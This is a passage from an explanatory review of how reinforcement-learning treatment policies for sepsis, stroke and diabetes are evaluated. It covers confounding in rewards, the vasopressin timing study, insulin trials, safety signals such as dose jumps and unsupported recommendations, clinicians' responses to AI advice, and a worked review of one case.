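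The choice of method can change which policy looks best. *Position* (2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate learned policies, reports more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied greatly with the evaluation metric and the definitions of states, actions and rewards, and random policies sometimes beat learned ones.

### Confounding inside the reward

The definition of the reward can make a policy appear beneficial. Rhee (2026) showed this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using records of 44,894 stroke patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. (A different Rhee led the review of preventable sepsis deaths.) The policy chose among six drug strategies to prevent further clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms)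 to 6 (death).

Rhee first estimated the policy's advantage over physicians with fitted Q evaluation, the usual method. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and replaced the outcome in the reward with the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The reward is then about zero for a patient who did as well as expected, however ill they were at the start.

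| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 (+0.0001 to +0.014) |
| Three-month outcome and early deterioration | +0.0101 (+0.006 to +0.014) |
| Three-month outcome, baseline prognosis removed | +0.0033 (–0.001 to +0.008) |
| Three-month outcome and early deterioration, baseline prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 (–0.002 to +0.007) |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 (+0.006 to +0.020) |
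| One-year outcome, baseline prognosis removed | –0.0004 (–0.005 to +0.004) |

The reward can mislead even when the choice of drug makes no difference. Suppose mild patients end up with an average score of 1 and severe patients with an average of 4, and each point lowers the reward by a sixth of a unit. The average reward is then –0.17 for mild patients and –0.67 for severe ones. If the evaluation model doesn't fully separate the two groups, whatever drug the mild patients usually received looks better, and a policy that recommends it to everyone appears to improve on physicians' decisions. Subtracting the expected scores of 1 and 4 brings the average reward to zero in both groups and removes the false advantage.

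With a perfect model, removing the baseline prognosis would not change the estimated gain. A patient's expected outcome before treatment is the same whichever policy follows, so subtracting it shifts the value of every policy equally. The drop in the gain is therefore a sign that the original estimate had not fully accounted for how ill patients were. The prediction also used more baseline features than the policy did (743, compared with 421), so it could remove differences that the policy's data did not include.

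The one-year results allow a cleaner comparison than the three-month results. The original three-month reward included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. The adjusted version dropped both, which may explain part of the change. For the one-year outcome, Rhee subtracted the average outcome in one version and each patient's own expected outcome in the other, and the gain still disappeared.

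The three-month estimates were also unstable. When Rhee removed the baseline prognosis from the three-month outcome but not from early deterioration, the gain fell from +0.0101 to –0.0065. Removing it from both gave a gain of +0.0025. These changes are as large as the original gain.

All of these gains are clinically tiny. One point on the Rankin scale is worth 0.167, so even a gain of 0.0101 is only about 6% of a point. The study is more useful for showing that a statistically convincing gain (p = 0.0002) can disappear than as evidence that physicians missed a large one.

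The gain of +0.0101 had also passed a check for hidden confounding, with an E-value of 18.37. This isn't comparable to the 1.46 in the vasopressin study discussed earlier, because Rhee had to use an unusual conversion that depends on the standard error, so a more precise estimate automatically gets a higher E-value. Rhee mainly objects to relying on the E-value because it covers unrecorded factors that influence both treatment and outcome, while the problem here was recorded severity that had entered through the reward.

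Across the 20 hospitals, the policy's estimated advantage was larger where physicians agreed with it less (a rank correlation of –0.495, p = 0.027), but the correlation nearly disappeared (–0.026) after Rhee removed the baseline prognosis from the reward. The original correlation is therefore weak evidence that those hospitals had the most to gain from following the policy. It also relied on the values that the policy had learned in training, which Rhee found to be 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q evaluation. As explained earlier, a program that picks the highest estimate tends to favor lucky results. Fitted Q evaluation has no such step because the policy is fixed.

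The study has several limits:

- The hospitals were specialist centers that followed guidelines closely, so a policy had little room to improve on their care. The result doesn't rule out larger gains elsewhere.
- Over 98% of the recorded features barely changed between the two decisions, so this was close to a single-decision problem. Intensive care is very different.
- The prediction of baseline prognosis may have absorbed some real benefit from treatment. Rhee's cautious estimate is up to 27%, which would raise the +0.0033 to only about +0.0045.
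- The effective sample size for reweighting was 0.21% of the patients, so the results depend on fitted Q evaluation and its model.

Evidence from other methods supported the same conclusion. Rhee compared the drugs directly, without a learned policy, and found no significant difference in the risk of another stroke. Sepsis researchers could run the same check on their rewards, since survival also depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start.

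### When to start vasopressin

The OVISS study, discussed earlier for its missing data on antibiotics and infection control, is a good example of how much can be learned from old records. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied patients who were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Every hour, for up to five days, the learned rule recommended either starting a second drug, vasopressin, or waiting.

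The team learned the rule from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals, in three separate datasets. In those three datasets, the rule would have used vasopressin far more often than clinicians did:

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
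| Median time after the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |

The rule and clinicians differ mainly in who gets vasopressin, since their median start times are only an hour apart. In the Boston dataset, the rule started it an hour later than clinicians did. The rule would have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 patients who never received it.

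The lower mortality mentioned earlier, when clinicians' decisions agreed with the rule (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91), is an association, not the effect of the drug. Agreement also includes hours when the rule recommended waiting and the clinician waited.

This is better evidence than a U-curve, which compares patients without considering why they were treated differently. Kalimouttou and colleagues gave more weight to decisions that were unusual for the patient's condition at that hour. They also adjusted for changes in condition over time, whereas the sepsis regression described earlier adjusted for SOFA only at the start. They tested the rule in hospitals whose data had not been used to develop it, and the results were broadly consistent across the three datasets.

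They also compared the rule with simple alternatives, such as starting vasopressin when lactate rises above 4 mmol/L. Treatment that matched these alternatives was associated with higher mortality, so matching a plausible rule was not enough to produce the favorable result. However, the simple rules start the drug in sicker patients, so confounding could make them look worse.

The team also ran two tests in which a sound analysis should find no association. In the first, they replaced death with an arbitrary outcome, whether a death occurred in an odd or an even time block. Agreement with the rule was not significantly associated with this outcome (1.17, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.44). The test may catch a faulty analysis, but it can't detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in an odd block than in an even one. A more demanding test would use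 an outcome that depends on severity but can't be affected by vasopressin.

In the second test, they replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Agreement with that rule was not significantly associated with mortality either (1.10, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.30). This test is more informative than the first because it resembles the comparison with a policy that ignores the patient's condition. But confounding may affect the two rules differently, so the test doesn't rule out confounding in the learned rule's results.

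The main result also depended on how the team set up the problem. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights on the parts of the reward, the association with mortality was no longer significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). Zhao argues that sensitivity to the reward should be a main analysis, because if small changes lead to very different policies, researchers have found a problem with the specification rather than a winning policy. The vasopressin results were not that sensitive, since the estimates didn't reverse, but they weaken the case for this rule.

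Clinicians chose who got vasopressin, and no adjustment can make up for that. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier vasopressin may partly reflect closer attention from clinicians, which could itself improve survival. If so, following the rule without that attention would bring less benefit. The team concludes that the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

### Tests on patients

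Researchers can take lower-risk steps between studying old records and running a full trial. One is silent deployment, in which the policy makes recommendations in real time but no clinician sees them. Researchers can then check whether the data arrive in time and how often the policy would disagree with clinicians, but they can't learn whether following the policy would help, because nobody's treatment changes.

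Blood sugar control is easier to test prospectively than sepsis treatment. Staff can measure blood sugar several times a day, so they soon see the effect of an insulin dose and can correct a poor one. Each patient also provides many outcomes, rather than the single outcome of survival or death that a sepsis patient provides.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used several progressively stronger methods to test an insulin policy learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A comparison much like a U-curve showed that patients usually had better blood sugar when their actual dose was close to the recommended one. Without the stronger tests, confounding could have explained this entire association.

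Instead, they asked 15 physicians to recommend doses for 40 patients and compared the doses with those of an expert panel. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior physicians. This measures agreement with experts, so it has the weaknesses of any clinician benchmark.

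After testing the policy inside a hospital's computer system, the team used it to treat 16 patients. The patients' mean daily blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, so it can't show that the policy caused the drop. Blood sugar often improves in hospital, where staff adjust insulin daily and control meals. The trial does show that using the policy was feasible, with no sign of serious harm in a very small group.

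Several of the same researchers later took part in a randomised trial comparing an AI system's insulin doses with those of senior endocrinologists, reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). According to a 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time over five days in the AI group and 73.6% in the physician group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from –2.7 to 8.0. This met the trial's standard for showing that the system was no worse than the specialists, but did not show that it was better.

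Sepsis policies lack this kind of evidence, in which random assignment removes the confounding that affects old records. However, it covers only blood sugar over five days. The review describes the system only as driven by machine learning, so the trial may not have tested a policy that learned from patients' outcomes in the way the 2023 one did.

Some studies use the word "validation" for judgments about a policy's recommendations. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* reports three phases of human validation for an insulin policy. The phases measured dosing errors and ratings of safety, effectiveness and acceptability. Such judgments are useful for catching dangerous advice but can't show that patients would do better.

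Randomisation is easiest when the decisions carry little risk. In a micro-randomised trial, a program repeatedly decides at random whether to send a patient a message, such as a reminder to exercise, so each person contributes many small experiments. Zhao notes that studies of such messages are randomised more often than studies of treatment, but usually measure short-term behaviour rather than lasting health. Repeatedly randomising a septic patient's vasopressor dose would be much harder to justify.

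A sepsis trial would also have to be large. About 40% of the patients in the three outside vasopressin datasets died in hospital. If the rule lowered the odds of death by 19%, mortality would fall to about 35%, and by a standard calculation the trial would need roughly 1,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true relative reduction were closer to the 5% seen in the earlier trials of vasopressin and related drugs, each group would need more than 9,000.

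A trial is even harder when the policy and clinicians often agree. Suppose the policy's advice would change treatment for only a fifth of patients and would lower their mortality by 5 percentage points. Mortality across the whole group would fall by 1 point, and detecting that takes about 25 times as many patients as detecting a 5-point difference. A more efficient trial would randomise patients only when the policy and the clinician disagree and the clinician considers both treatments acceptable. This would directly test whether the difference in treatment affects outcomes, but it would exclude the cases in which clinicians are most confident that the policy is wrong.

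Such a trial would have to assign the treatment itself. If clinicians only see the policy's advice and remain free to ignore it, the trial measures what clinicians do with the advice. In the experiment on complex sepsis cases, physicians given a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. A trial of advice could therefore succeed with a mediocre policy, or fail with a good one that clinicians don't trust. The effect of the advice is the more relevant result for a hospital deciding whether to install the system, but it isn't enough to judge whether the policy's treatment was better than the clinician's.

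If a trial succeeds and hospitals adopt the policy, they will need to keep checking it, because patients, staffing and standard care change. This will get harder as more clinicians follow the advice. Once nearly every patient in a given clinical state gets the recommended treatment, new records will contain almost nothing about the alternatives.

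## Which disagreements are warnings, and what should follow?

In any large set of records, a learned policy disagrees with clinicians thousands of times, far too often to test each disagreement in a trial. Some of these disagreements are safety signals, patterns that don't prove harm but should be investigated before anyone uses the policy. Disagreement is most worrying when clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment to similar patients, when the recommended dose changes suddenly, when the recommendation contradicts physiology or guidelines, or when a different, equally arbitrary choice in the analysis would have changed it.

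### Treatments that clinicians rarely gave

Ji and colleagues, who rebuilt the AI Clinician, ranked its states by how often clinicians had chosen the action that the policy recommends. In the 100 lowest-ranked states, clinicians had chosen it 1.5% of the time, or about six times per state, compared with about 155 times for their most common choice. These 100 states account for 26% of the steps in the training data, so the problem extends beyond a few unusual patients.

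Most of these rare recommendations were for more treatment than clinicians usually gave. In 99 of the 100 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the states, and in 49 it recommended a dose in the upper half of the range. This is the opposite of the undertreatment described earlier for the sickest patients, but the cause is the same. Most milder patients go without vasopressors, so the rare treatments among them are the heavy ones.

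Lu, Shahn and colleagues used a different learning method in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* and found both patterns. Their policies were 5 to 7 times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5, but rarely gave high-risk patients the maximum doses that physicians commonly used.

Low support means that a treatment's estimated benefit is based on very few patients. It doesn't show that the treatment is bad, because a good treatment may also be rare.

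### Sudden changes of dose

Clinicians usually raise or lower a vasopressor gradually. Norepinephrine has a half-life of seconds to minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. If a policy bases doses only on the patient's current state, nothing keeps the changes gradual, and the recommendation can jump from no drug to the highest dose when the patient moves into a neighboring state.

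Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) counted these jumps in vasopressor dose in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. They adapted Raghu and colleagues' 2017 method and tested the resulting policy on 2,160 patients. The largest possible jump between consecutive steps was 0.786 µg/kg/min, from no vasopressor to the middle of the top dose level or back.

The team then trained a modified policy. They added the latest dose change to the patient's state and penalised the largest jumps in dose during training.

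| | Clinicians | Learned policy | Modified policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one jump of the largest size | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The modified policy still made the largest jump in three times as many patients as clinicians did. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.91, about a quarter of the original policy's 3.74. We can't tell from these estimates whether the safer policy is less effective or whether much of the original advantage came from treatment that no clinician would want to give.

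The first policy would have made dangerous dose jumps in a third of patients, yet both policies produced the familiar U-curve, which Jia and colleagues took as a sign that each was valid. A U-curve can't show these jumps because it compares doses one step at a time.

The 35% figure also has a weakness, because the team applied the policy to patients whom clinicians were treating, so each new state followed from the clinicians' doses. If doctors had followed the policy, later states would have been different, and the jumps could have been rarer or more common.

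### Advice in the wrong direction

Clinicians can roughly judge the direction of a policy's advice against the usual order of treatment in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes clinicians setting a target for mean arterial pressure (traditionally above 65 mm Hg), giving fluids until the patient stops improving, and then starting vasopressors if the shock persists. But the article also notes that a single target doesn't suit everyone and that the balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated. A policy that starts vasopressors early therefore isn't necessarily wrong, but it is much harder to defend one that gives the maximum dose to a patient whose blood pressure is already high.

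In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used this idea to test the AI Clinician. The team, which included some of the AI Clinician's developers, worked with clinical experts to define four decisions that are probably unsafe. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions and how often the policy would have.

| Unsafe decision | Patient's condition | How often clinicians made it in that condition |
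|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mm Hg | 54% |
| Highest dose of vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little blood volume | 54% |
| Highest dose of fluid | Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 37% |

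Clinicians made one of the four unsafe decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points. The AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079 points, about 7% fewer. Its rate was significantly lower for three of the four decisions, but not for withholding fluid when both pressures were low. After the team retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe decision, the number fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than clinicians.

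Some disagreements may therefore count in the policy's favor. But a rate of 54% is so high that many of these decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians mostly left low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate. They may have tolerated it because those patients were otherwise fairly well. Other patients were probably near the end of life, despite the team's attempt to exclude them. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose in some cases, such as after certain brain haemorrhages, to keep blood flowing to the brain.

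The totals also don't show whether the AI Clinician avoided the clinicians' unsafe decisions or made different ones. The retrained version's improvement is unsurprising, since the team tested it on the four rules they had used to penalise it. The improvement reveals little about hazards outside those rules, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. The team also didn't measure what happened to patients after the unsafe decisions, so the study compares adherence to expert rules, not harm.

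### Advice that depends on arbitrary choices

If two equally reasonable versions of an analysis recommend different treatments for the same patient, the method offers no way to choose between them. When Gottesman and colleagues reran their clustering from new random starting points, agreement with the first policy was only 26%. When they also increased the number of clusters from 100 to 200, agreement fell to 14%. These figures are for exact matches among 25 actions, so some of the mismatches may have been small differences in dose, but even a small difference in a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on a random starting point.

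Lu and colleagues examined such choices using records of 7,956 sepsis patients. They changed one part of the design at a time and looked at how often the resulting policy recommended each dose.

| Source of the decisions | Share of steps with no vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84% |
| Main policy, one-hour steps | 40% |
| Main policy trained from five random starts | 27% to 48% |
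| Policy with another kind of network to summarise the patient's history | 23% |
| Policy without information on earlier treatment | 0% |
| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74% |
| Main policy, four-hour steps | 29% |

The policy that lacked information on earlier treatment recommended a vasopressor at every step. Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure, but one has already had six litres of fluid and the other has had none. Doctors are less likely to give the first patient more fluid, and that patient is also more likely to do badly. If the data leave out the six litres, giving more fluid appears to improve outcomes. The program then learns to treat too much, because it can't account for the harm that builds up from earlier doses.

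Lu and colleagues point out that sensitivity to a design choice can mean either that the choice matters or that the results are unreliable. Treatment history clearly matters, so researchers should include it. But there is no clinical reason to prefer one network over the other, and the random starts are arbitrary. The policies from different random starts had similar estimated values, so the evaluation couldn't identify the best one either.

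The length of a step is a less arbitrary choice, but its effect is hard to predict. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays. When they used a fixed estimate of the clinician policy, the policies learned with one- and two-hour steps were the most stable and did best overall. That pattern disappeared when a neural network learned the clinician policy during training. With the neural network, 9 of 16 results had an effective sample size below the team's minimum, compared with 2 of 16 with the fixed estimate. Most survival estimates were between 91% and 98%, close to the clinicians' 94%, although the policies distributed treatments very differently from clinicians.

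Long time steps can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises at 1:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 1:30. If both fall within the same four-hour step, researchers usually match the insulin with measurements from the previous step, to avoid using information from after the decision. The extra insulin then appears to come before the high blood sugar and to cause it.

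In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) examined cases in real intensive care records where a change in insulin had followed a glucose reading, and found this reversal in over 70% of them. They then simulated a trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients, which let them measure how well each policy actually worked. Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data. Yet fitted Q evaluation on data divided into two- or four-hour steps predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the simulated clinician's. Policies trained with the original timings mostly did better than the simulated clinician, and their evaluations were reasonably accurate.

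The simulation may exaggerate the problem for sepsis. Its patients were much simpler than real ones, and it spaced decisions at random, whereas clinicians return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Even so, researchers could check the evaluation against the truth, which is rarely possible, and it was wrong in the dangerous direction. The practice is also widespread, since 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had divided or resampled their data in this way.

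### When agreement is a warning

Close agreement with clinicians is worrying when their own choices look doubtful, or when a policy has learned those choices without the reasons for them. A policy that matched clinicians perfectly would repeat all 21,489 unsafe decisions that Festor and colleagues counted. In the lactate audit described earlier, for example, a model matched clinicians' doses closely but reduced treatment as patients got worse.

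Agreement can also be high simply because clinicians usually withhold vasopressors. In the data that Lu and colleagues used, a policy that never gave vasopressors would match clinicians' vasopressor decisions at 84% of the one-hour steps.

Wanjari reported that a new sepsis policy agreed with clinicians on 97.9% of "extreme" actions, and presented this as evidence of safety. But extreme actions include giving no treatment as well as giving very high doses of both drugs. If 97 of every 100 extreme actions were decisions to give nothing, a policy could match all of those, miss two of the three high-dose decisions and still score 98%.

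Wanjari also found that the new policy agreed with clinicians on 86% of decisions at the end of a stay, compared with 75% for a standard policy, and took this to mean that the new policy handled discharges and crises well. However, patients about to leave intensive care usually need neither drug, and the last decisions before a death may follow a switch to comfort care. The agreement rate would be more informative if it covered only patients who were still receiving active treatment and needed at least one of the drugs.

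### How clinicians respond to conflicting advice

Hospitals may assume that a doctor will catch any bad recommendation. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed how 24 intensive care clinicians handled advice from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician. Each clinician made decisions about four patients, three of them with the AI's help. The researchers chose moments when the AI's advice differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

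With the advice, participants chose the same direction of treatment as the AI for both drugs 42% of the time. Without seeing it, they did so 33% of the time. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but didn't noticeably change how often participants followed it. (Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so practice may have affected these results.)

The researchers identified four patterns of behavior:

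- Seven participants ignored the advice.
- Twelve negotiated with it. For example, they might accept the fluid recommendation but reject the vasopressor, or wait to see whether fluid worked first.
- Three either accepted a recommendation completely or dismissed it, depending on how sure they were.
- Two always accepted at least part of it.

Eleven participants said they would want more information from the bedside. One said if the AI disagreed about fluid, they would raise the patient's legs and do an ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. This would be a good response because it provides information that neither the policy nor the clinician has yet.

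The study can't show whether participants were right to reject the advice, because nobody knew which treatment was best. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, avoided this problem by writing the recommendations themselves and making some clearly dangerous. They put 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a bedside chart and a member of the research team playing a nurse. Each physician received safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two, and said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out each recommendation.

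The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which made them easier to notice than slightly excessive doses would be. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may make physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice.

These rates also mean that a clinician's rejection alone is weak evidence that a recommendation is unsafe. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. Physicians would stop about 42 of those, along with about 276 safe ones, so only 13% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe. A hospital would have to look at why clinicians reject recommendations as well as how many they reject.

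Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, found that the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when its advice was unsafe. They didn't look noticeably more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest increase. The 2025 paper found no extra attention to the patient's chart or monitor. Physicians seem to have recognised the extreme doses without investigating the reasons for them.

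### Reviewing one case in order

Ji and colleagues developed trajectory inspection, a method for investigating disagreements before a policy is used to treat patients. They pick cases in which the policy recommends an unusually aggressive treatment, or in which the model predicts a much better outcome than the patient had. They then simulate the patient's stay under the policy, and a clinician compares the simulations with the real measurements and notes. If something looks wrong, they check whether the same problem appears across the whole dataset.

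One of their cases was a woman who met the study's criteria for sepsis but was in intensive care to recover from heart bypass surgery. About 20 hours into her stay, clinicians had almost stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. A review could proceed as follows:

1. **Check support.** Her state appeared 632 times in the training data, and clinicians had chosen the recommended action only six times. All six patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who received the commonest treatment, 30 mL of fluid and no vasopressor. If the two treatments were equally good, six out of six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The policy's preference therefore has almost no evidence behind it.
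2. **Look for missing information.** Her notes showed signs of fluid in the lungs about 12 hours into her stay, and doctors were using diuretics to remove fluid gently. The model didn't know that she was recovering from heart surgery. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* describes a similar danger, in which incomplete fluid records lead an AI system to recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly overloaded.
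3. **Check stability.** The AI Clinician's method excludes actions that clinicians took fewer than five times in a state. With a minimum of seven, the policy could not have recommended this treatment. A full check would also relearn the policy with different clusters, step lengths and random starts, and count how many versions gave her the same advice.
4. **Check clinical direction.** Her measurements were mostly normal, and nothing indicated that she needed help with her blood pressure. More fluid could have worsened the fluid in her lungs, and restarting a vasopressor would have reversed her recovery plan. The simulation was also implausible, because her blood pressure barely changed after the vasopressor, which normally works within half an hour.
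5. **Decide what to do.** The recommendation fails every check, so the right response is to reject it. The low minimum applies to every state, so the researchers should raise it and relearn the policy before reviewing more cases. In reality, the woman went home in good condition five days after surgery.

The first two steps, and much of the fourth, come directly from trajectory inspection. The fourth can also use the unsafe decisions defined by Festor and colleagues and the limit on dose jumps from Jia and colleagues. Gottesman, Lu and their colleagues tested the stability of whole policies, but applying their tests to one patient's recommendation is new. The order of the steps and the rules for the final decision also combine these methods rather than follow a published protocol, and nobody has tested whether they prevent harm. The support check comes first because a computer can run it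 on every recommendation, while reading notes takes a clinician's time.

The response should depend on the findings. Suppose 200 of the 632 patients had received the recommended treatment and done well, but this woman's notes showed fluid in her lungs. Her doctors' decision should then take precedence over the policy's recommendation, because they have important information that the policy lacks.

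If the notes contained nothing unusual but different versions of the policy recommended different doses with similar estimated values, it would be better to show several options, as set-valued policies do. The display should include the number of patients whose data support each one. Some participants in the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues found a comparison of alternatives convincing, but others worried that showing what most clinicians had done would spread common mistakes.

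A trial makes sense when many similar patients received each treatment, the advice is stable and clinically plausible, and clinicians disagree. The rule for starting vasopressin earlier comes closest to meeting these conditions among the examples so far. But before choosing the exact rule to test, researchers should find out why its link with lower mortality weakened under some changes to the design.
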